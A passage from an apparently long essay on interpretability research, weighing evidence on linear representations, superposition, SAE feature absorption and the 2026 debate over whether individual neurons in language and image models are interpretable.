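The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda noticed that some of the model's neurons were active on every other move. On odd moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on even moves it responded to the opposite colors. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model predicts moves for both players, so it makes sense for it to record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether the disc is black.

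This would explain why the linear probes failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t with any weights, but it can't multiply them. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it gets all of those right and guesses the colour of every disc, it will be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to what Li's group found. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes succeeded because they learned to do the multiplication themselves.

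Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with the new labels and tested them on 1,000 new games. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
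| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The simpler probe with the right labels did better than the more powerful probe with the wrong labels. The control on an untrained network wasn't very informative, though, because its probe was right at most 37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "empty".

The repair kept the core claim that features are directions and dropped the auxiliary assumption that the features were "black" and "white". It was risky because informed people disagreed about whether the representation was linear. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear. Nanda, who learned of their discussion only later, had taken Li's interventions as moderate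 evidence against the linear view.

Olah's prediction didn't name the underlying features, so by itself it was a bit like saying there must be a backup head somewhere. Nanda's labels made it specific, with the same rule for every square on the board. He also found the rule by looking at neurons, not by trying labels until a linear probe worked, so the probe's accuracy confirmed a novel prediction.

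Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions by intervening on its activations. If it does, adding a multiple of the "mine" direction should make it treat an opponent's disc as the player's own. They tried this on 1,000 positions and got an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without intervention and 0.12 for Li's more complicated method. They also removed discs by adding the "empty" direction, which Li's group hadn't tried, and got 0.02 errors. They had to choose how large a multiple to add and in how many layers, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a different linear intervention that also changed the model's predicted moves at certain layers.

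By Lakatos's standard the new labels are a genuine finding, because they led to other discoveries. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. The model also has a direction for discs that have just changed colour, which nobody had expected.

It doesn't explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, the model often works out the legal moves before the layer where probes can read the whole board correctly, so it may have simpler ways of finding moves when few squares are left. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. That supports the claim that such models track the board, but not specifically the claim about "mine" and "theirs".

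Nanda and colleagues also point out a danger in this kind of repair. Suppose a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. The "real" feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". If researchers can choose new features after every failed probe, no probe can count against the linear representation hypothesis. In Othello, the interventions let Nanda and colleagues check their choice of features.

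### Circles and onions

The next two anomalies were harder to deal with, because the trouble lay in the word "linear" and not in the choice of features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE latents together and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day n sits roughly at

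(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

in some plane within the activations. The months form a circle too. A circle suits calendar arithmetic, because two steps on from Saturday leads to Monday without any special rule for the end of the week.

To see whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

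Any two ordinary features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of a truly two-dimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as directions for different dog breeds might be. Real data don't fit this definition exactly, so the researchers measure how closely a feature fits and admit that the resulting score may be subjective.

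Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep updating a single list of numbers, to repeat a sequence. They first expected the networks to store each token in its own linear subspace, meaning its own set of directions, and then considered subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. They settled on a third hypothesis, that the networks distinguish positions by magnitude. In a simplified version, a token might add a vector of length 1 if it comes first, 0.1 if second and 0.01 if third. The researchers compare these nested scales to the layers of an onion, and any single direction cuts through several of them.

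Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only the onion solution, while those with 128 or more units stored tokens in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues presented the small networks as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis and didn't broaden the meaning of "linear" to include them.

### A wider meaning of "linear"

The paper on circles first had a blunter title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), which started a discussion about whether a circle in a plane is non-linear or just has more than one dimension. Engels's group agreed with the second description and changed the title.

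Olah argued for a wider definition of "linear" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He said that Anthropic's earlier definition had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He wanted to keep only the second, which makes two demands:

- *Composition as addition.* When several features are present, the network adds their representations together.
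- *Intensity as scaling.* When a feature is more strongly present, its representation gets longer but keeps its direction.

The formula then becomes a = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where f₁ can be a single number or a short list of numbers, such as a position on a circle, and V₁ turns it into a pattern of activation.

Olah's main argument was that most interpretability methods need little change if some features are circles, but if features don't add up, researchers have to rethink matters as basic as how to interpret a network's weights. The evidence from Othello still counts under the wider definition, because a fixed meaning such as "Tuesday" or "mine" still corresponds to a direction. Olah thought that definitions should change as people learn more, and recommended Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematicians improved their definitions. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised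 an appendix extending its original definition to multi-dimensional features but had never published it. So the idea was older than Engels's circles, but nobody outside Anthropic can check what the unpublished version would have ruled out.

Smith was less impressed by this sort of move. In the comments on his post, he cited the circles as evidence that the one-dimensional picture is incomplete. He allowed that someone might fit them in "by adding a lot of epicycles", the extra circles of Ptolemy's astronomy, but thought this would count against independent one-dimensional features. He also said that people often rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer. Another commenter pointed out that we can't tell with existing techniques whether the strong hypothesis is false, or true but with features people can't interpret. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have the same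 way out as in the squared-distance example.

The charge of epicycles is fair against someone who insists that the circle is really two one-dimensional features, its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Anyone can describe a circle that way, but neither coordinate means much on its own. The charge is less fair to Olah, who openly gave up the claim that features are one-dimensional. His version should instead be judged by whether it still rules anything out.

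### What the wider hypothesis forbids

If a feature could have any number of dimensions, no result could contradict the hypothesis, because a researcher could call the entire activation one feature. Engels's group avoids this by requiring many features that are low-dimensional, irreducible and rarely active. But researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for "low" or "irreducible", so they still have some room to adjust what counts as a feature.

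Olah's scaling rule is stricter. It excludes the onion representation, because shrinking a token's representation there changes which position the token belongs to, not how strongly it is present. The small recurrent networks are therefore still a counterexample. A defender can limit the hypothesis to large language models, as Engels and colleagues do, but this gives up the claim about neural networks in general.

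Under the same rule, the angle in a circle of weekdays should determine the day, and the distance from the centre should show only how strongly that day is present. Engels's group did find an "intensity" direction that affects the radius, which makes the shape more like a cone than a circle. But Olah was responding to their work, so this finding is weak evidence for his definition.

Olah also suggested a test of whether the week is one two-dimensional feature or a collection of separate ones. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues tried something similar with Mistral 7B. Adding "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next, as expected if the days lie on a continuous circle.

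Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this test with better controls, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but explicit clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they pushed. So the model does represent the time of day, but apparently not in the positions between days on the circle.

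Earlier in 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model around the circle and saw its answers change smoothly, which seemed to support continuity. Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes only when they intervened near the end of the network, where activations translate almost directly into output. When they intervened at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between days either. They formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

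One of their results fits Olah's scaling rule rather well. They gave the model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. Activations moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, rather than around the circle from one day towards the other, as they should have if the gaps represented uncertainty. When the wording favoured neither day, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when it committed to one. The rule predicts this if uncertainty about a day counts as a weaker presence of that day, although the researchers weren't testing Olah's definition.

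Evidence from other work on curved representations, or manifolds, is also mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite studies that found helices for numbers and structured representations of places, times and colours. In several studies they cite, changing an activation along such a shape systematically changed a model's behaviour. So the idea that multi-dimensional features exist and affect behaviour has held up for concepts other than weekdays. But they also cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and colleagues found that Llama represents cyclic concepts in circles but reasons about them using base-10 addition. This casts some doubt on the claim that the circles are the basic unit of the computation. Two other groups found that such shapes can arise from statistical patterns in the training data, so finding a circle is not enough to show that a model calculates with it.

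The prediction of continuity has failed for weekdays, so it is more natural to think of them as seven ordinary features that happen to lie in a plane. This conclusion is uncertain because Gupta's group relied partly on the assumption that a network is least sensitive to small changes around the activations it normally produces, and they say this needs more work. Weekdays are also an unfavourable case for continuity because there are only seven. Colours vary continuously, so the same experiments on colours would be a fairer test.

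## Superposition as an explanation of neurons with several meanings

Researchers look for features in directions partly because single neurons were often hard to interpret. They had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, many neurons near the input seemed to do so. But neuron 4e:55, in a later layer, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem seemed worse in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

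### How superposition absorbed the anomaly

The explanation that failed was that a network contains features people can understand and that each feature has its own neuron. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues kept the first claim and dropped the second. They suggested that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. They called this superposition. It made the cat-and-car neuron unsurprising, because one neuron can represent two features without much confusion if they rarely occur together.

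Their evidence was a single circuit in InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to feed into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw.

In 2020 this repair ruled out very little, because superposition could explain a neuron that responded to unrelated things, and a neuron that responded to only one thing could be explained by saying the network had enough neurons to give that feature its own. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three. In one of them, the network has no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose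 two neurons represent cats as (0.7, 0.7) and cars as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds equally to both, even though the two directions are at right angles and so don't overlap.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the idea testable. They trained small networks on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. A network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then rebuild the original:

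h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is an adjustable offset for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

To see how two neurons can hold five features, give each feature a direction and space the directions evenly, 72° apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cat | 0.31 | 0.95 |
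| Car | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Flower | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 2 responds to both cats and cars, which are unrelated. To check for a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. For a picture of a cat, this gives 1 for cat, 0.31 each for clock and car, and −0.81 each for flower and boat. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU sets the four wrong readings to zero and leaves cat at 0.69. Larger weights would bring cat back to 1.

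The scheme breaks down when two features occur together. A clock and a car add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly what a faint cat would produce, so the network's output indicates a faint cat and neither the clock nor the car. This kind of error is called interference, and it matters less when features are rarer. If each of the five features independently appears in half of all pictures, 81% of pictures contain at least two of them, compared with only about one in a thousand if each feature appears in 1% of pictures.

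So the hypothesis now implied that superposition should occur much more with rare features than with common ones. The trained networks behaved this way, and the change to superposition was abrupt, like a phase change in physics. They also arranged their features in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues found that networks could do at least some computation on features in superposition. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* gives a later example, a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names. A network trained on the same task used partly the same mechanism.

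These results make superposition a genuine finding about small networks. For large networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Superposition may also explain why changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Elhage's group argued that interference causes these mistakes, because small changes to several features can look like a different feature, as the clock and the car looked like a cat. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extend this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They offer four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of such mistakes, and possibly the main one, though they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

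### A latent that misses "short"

If networks store features as overlapping directions, a method for finding those directions should recover clean features. SAEs are meant to do this, but they produced a new anomaly. Some of their latents stay inactive on inputs that plainly have the feature the latent seems to represent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a task in which a language model names the first letter of a word. They mostly used Gemma-2-2B, for which Google DeepMind has published a large set of SAEs. For each letter they trained a linear probe and found the SAE latent whose direction matched the probe best. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. In one layer-3 SAE, the best latent for S was number 6510, which was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". They worked out what had happened as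 follows:

1. On "short", a different latent was active, number 1085, which responds to that word in its various forms, such as "SHORT".
2. The direction of latent 1085 contained a little of the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S".
3. Ablating latent 1085 did far more damage to the model's answer for "short" than ablating any other latent.
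4. They removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085 and ablated what was left. This had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on that part.

The latent for "short" had taken over the job of representing that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

They trace it to SAE training, which penalises using many latents at once. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" needs both to be active on this word. If the direction for "short" already includes "starts with S", one latent is enough and the reconstruction is just as good. The "starts with S" latent must then stay inactive on "short", or the SAE would add that property twice.

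To test this cause, Chanin and colleagues created synthetic data with four features, each with its own direction. One feature appeared in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then changed only one condition, making the second feature appear only when the first was present, though still in 5% of inputs. After this change, the first latent did not activate when the second feature appeared, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

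With separate latents, the first two features need 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input on average, and absorption reduces this to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss whenever one feature implies another in this way.

Someone could have saved the original label for latent 6510 by changing it to "starts with S, except for 'short'", much as one could say that all bread is nourishing except the batch that made people ill. Absorption is a more informative explanation because it implies that the exceptions should be words with a specific latent of their own, and that other SAEs trained to be sparse should have the same problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and in three families of models. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't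 remove it.

They also distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Splitting is fairly harmless here because the two latents together still cover the letter. Absorption is worse because it leaves unpredictable gaps in a latent, particularly if someone is using that latent to monitor a model for deception.

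So absorption is a genuine finding about SAEs. It means the missed words count against the auxiliary assumption that SAEs recover a network's features correctly, rather than against superposition. It doesn't support superposition itself, because the SAE still went wrong on artificial data with only four features, at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. The experiment also assumed that there were true features to recover, since the researchers had put them there.

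### What SAEs leave out

Even with all its latents in use, an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations exactly. Researchers write

activation = SAE reconstruction + error

and often add the error back when they experiment on latents, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the SAE itself doesn't alter the model's output. This is good experimental practice, but it means that the model may be relying on something that no latent describes.

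An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a model's activations at a single layer with only the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time. The model then usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit built from latents in several layers could lose more.

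Bushnaq thinks the usual way of reporting the loss conceals how many of a model's features an SAE misses. Papers give the increase in prediction error on an ordinary scale, but an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a good model are the hardest to get. An SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, might still raise the error only slightly. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true to him, but that converting a loss into an amount of compute is hard to do well. He also guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

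Calling the residue "error" doesn't explain what it is. It might be rare features that a bigger SAE would find, features that aren't directions, or activity that isn't made of features at all. A researcher who favours the first possibility can always ask for a bigger SAE, but this is only a protective patch unless she predicts which features the bigger SAE will add or how much of the residue will disappear.

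### A co-author of *Zoom In* rereads the evidence

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and his co-authors had misread the founding examples. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he claims that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are.

The Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers had studied it partly by generating images that activate it as strongly as possible. But the generating program could take shortcuts, and because the training data contained many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the images. The team made the program stay closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes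 the activation most negative. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect.

In the car-and-dog circuit, they concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera and looks the same on both sides. Cars can face the camera too, so it makes sense that a car feature feeds into these neurons. Cammarata also reports that nothing later in the network recovers "car" from the combination. This is strong evidence against the 2020 interpretation, which held that the network stored the car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it.

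The V shape is a new label for a known neuron, so it needs the same scrutiny as "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT. If the flames and the fireboat turned up during the search that suggested the label, they don't test it. Better tests would be V shapes that nobody used in the search, and cats drawn with perfectly round faces, which should not activate the neuron. The front-facing label could also be tested with dogs in profile.

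### Retrained and squeezed image networks

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in large ones different neurons responded to different kinds.

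A clean network with a new design can't show what was happening in the old one, so Cammarata also retrained the original design. Its deep layers were still messy, and he followed the least understandable neurons he could find. He says that they had grown into "reasonable, adjacent territory". This is the right experiment, but its result depends a good deal on who decides what is reasonable.

The boldest test, which 高 describes, cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Information couldn't bypass this layer, so if a shortage of neurons leads a network to combine unrelated features in one neuron, it should have done so here. Instead, all ten neurons were interpretable and responded to a broader range of related features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

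This result contradicts the simple idea that crowding causes arbitrary mixtures, but *Toy Models* had already replaced that idea with a more specific one, that superposition is supposed to work for rare features. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so a defender could fairly say that the squeezed layer was the wrong place to look. The results from smaller versions of the whole network are harder to explain this way, because particular kinds of car are rare and their neurons still merged with those for other cars. Someone could settle the matter by stating how many unrelated mixtures superposition predicts in a late layer, then squeezing that layer.

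*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports a contrary result for AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Its neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account than its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's design is also outdated. If that explains the result, the same comparison on his retrained networks should favour neurons.

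### How many jobs a neuron has

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

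He acknowledges that these numbers vary with the neuron's depth in the model, how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He says a single score should give only a broad idea of how clean a network is.

If auditors take a second look only at neurons that seem messy, they will correct errors in only one direction. The auditing tool reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs, but a closer look showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words. The new explanation may well be correct, and Cammarata writes that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to have an explanation like this. But some of the neurons that seemed clean might look messier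 after the same scrutiny.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron develops new meanings from its existing ones as the network trains. One neuron first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think that the network had combined them at random.

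Yet a chain of associations can connect almost anything. In an example 高 reports, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to dogs in fields of flowers and ends up at broccoli. A chain ending at tractors or honey would have been just as easy to find. The account can be proved wrong when it predicts the order of events. A neuron should respond to "do it yourself" only after it responds to "diy", and it shouldn't gain a meaning unrelated to those it already has. Researchers can check this by examining copies of a model saved during training. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds in every case he has seen.

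### What neurons do, apart from what activates them

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, make a more careful claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion study to the essay. They say that some neurons really are polysemantic, but that a neuron's important activations serve only a few functions, which a short description can capture. They also say that it would have counted against their claim if neurons rarely had identifiable roles on their own, took extreme values on inputs that no short description unites, or could not be described precisely enough to predict their activity.

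They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sets of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group of activations or one group that mattered far more than the others.

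Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The model could also estimate a neuron's strong activations word by word. Substituting these estimates for an ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
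- Working from the descriptions, the model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because it applies to text that didn't exist when the agents wrote the descriptions. The first result is easier to get than it sounds, because almost any description that mentions ships will separate passages about the Titanic from random text. It would be harder to separate the Titanic passages from passages about other shipwrecks.

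The study also changed what counts as a single function. Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron mainly by its connections and treat the topics that activate it as secondary. This is reasonable, but a neuron that responds to two unrelated topics may now count as having one function, whereas in 2020 it would have been an anomaly. The study therefore supports the claim that neurons have few functions, but not the separate claim that they have one meaning.

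In an outside check of the numbers, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, Tigges's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when one counts an expert that every token passes through. The best selection of neurons needs 12%.

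In two other models, neurons in the experts looked highly selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router depends less on what the token is. These findings mean that a full explanation of one predicted word could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they don't show that neurons have unrelated functions. The 90% figure hasn't been tested yet.

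*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches conclusions similar to Goodfire's, even though it came from the fellows programme at Anthropic, which did much of the work that made SAEs popular. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same pattern, multiplied by its activation, so it can respond to unrelated texts and still make the same contribution to each. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it makes "John" more likely in both cases.

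Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, as one would expect under superposition, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

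All of these tests depend on the texts the researchers chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These would be good tests because people want interpretability most when a model does something unexpected.

### Where superposition should occur

Perhaps both sides are right about different parts of the network. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, each list has 768 numbers, but the model has 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072), or 48 for every number in the list.

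In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into working parts. The neuron layers had fewer of these parts than neurons, but one would expect more of them than neurons if each neuron did several unrelated jobs. Her claim concerns well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with room to spare doesn't need compression anywhere.

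Although this looks a little like moving superposition to where Cammarata's evidence doesn't apply, Linsefors gives reasons that don't depend on his results, and she says plainly that neurons should not be in superposition. The location also matters for SAEs, because those that Chanin's group took from DeepMind and those that Bushnaq criticised work on the residual stream, so clean neurons wouldn't make them unnecessary.

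If many features share the stream's short list of numbers through superposition, some components should also have strong connections that serve no purpose, because the directions they write and read happen to overlap. Anthropic researchers had noticed many unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggested this explanation, but said they had no further evidence for it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a trained one-layer transformer. They scored each connection by how much it affects the output and by whether it helps or harms the model's predictions. If the hypothesis is right, some connections should have a large effect and do only harm, and the network is small enough for researchers to look for every one.

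### The reception and the interests involved

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article and reports three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the study that found onion-like representations, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes much overall.

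Hilton's objection could be correct even if every neuron had one clear job. Knowing what each neuron does is a long way from understanding the whole network, especially one with as many neurons as inneratom-ai's counts suggest. Cammarata concedes part of this, saying that his findings aren't a full solution and that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter. The charge that he had only a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, because Goodfire has since published its measurements and others have begun to test them.

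Goodfire has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring the company or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On the other side, researchers at several laboratories have spent years on SAEs. But people haven't simply argued for their employers. Goodfire published Gorton and Lewis's case for superposition in 2025, and Lewis also co-authored the study with Tigges. The best reason for caution is that Goodfire chose the model, the texts and the measures for its main results, so replications by outsiders matter more than usual.

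### What each account rules out

Both sides can explain away an awkward neuron. If a neuron looks clean, a supporter of superposition can say that the network gave this feature a neuron of its own, which also happens in the toy models. If it looks messy, Cammarata can say that the connection between its jobs is one that people haven't spotted yet. So it makes sense to ask of each claim what it rules out, and whether anyone has looked for that:

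| Claim | What it rules out | Who has looked |
|---|---|---|
| Networks hide features in combinations of neurons for later use | A combination that no later neuron reads | Cammarata, who found no reader in the only published example |
| Crowded neurons take on unrelated rare features | Small networks whose neurons merge only related things | Cammarata, in image networks, with results against the claim |
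| Neurons grow new jobs out of related old ones | A new job with no link to the old ones | Cammarata, by following neurons through training |
| A neuron contributes one concept at a time | Frequent contributions of two unrelated concepts | Shone and Dunlap, who found them in about 1% of cases or fewer |
| Features overlap in the residual stream | A stream without harmful accidental connections | Turner and colleagues, in a one-layer model |

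By this standard, superposition among neurons is a doubtful explanation of InceptionV1. The circuit used to introduce it failed its own test, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. But superposition does occur in small networks, and these problems mostly don't affect the case for it in the residual stream of large ones.

Recursive generalization is promising but unproven, mainly because "related" can be applied so loosely. A simple control would be to show judges sets of jobs, some from a single neuron and some drawn at random from different neurons, without saying which are which. If the judges found plausible links in the random sets nearly as often as in the real ones, the links that Cammarata finds within neurons would be no evidence that those neurons developed through recursive generalization.

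## Rival algorithms for the same small network

Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so disputes about superposition rest on samples. A network that combines shuffles of five cards has only 14,400 possible inputs, so a computer can test it on all of them in about two seconds. Even so, in 2023 and 2024 three teams each published a different explanation of how such networks work.

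### Matrices or cosets

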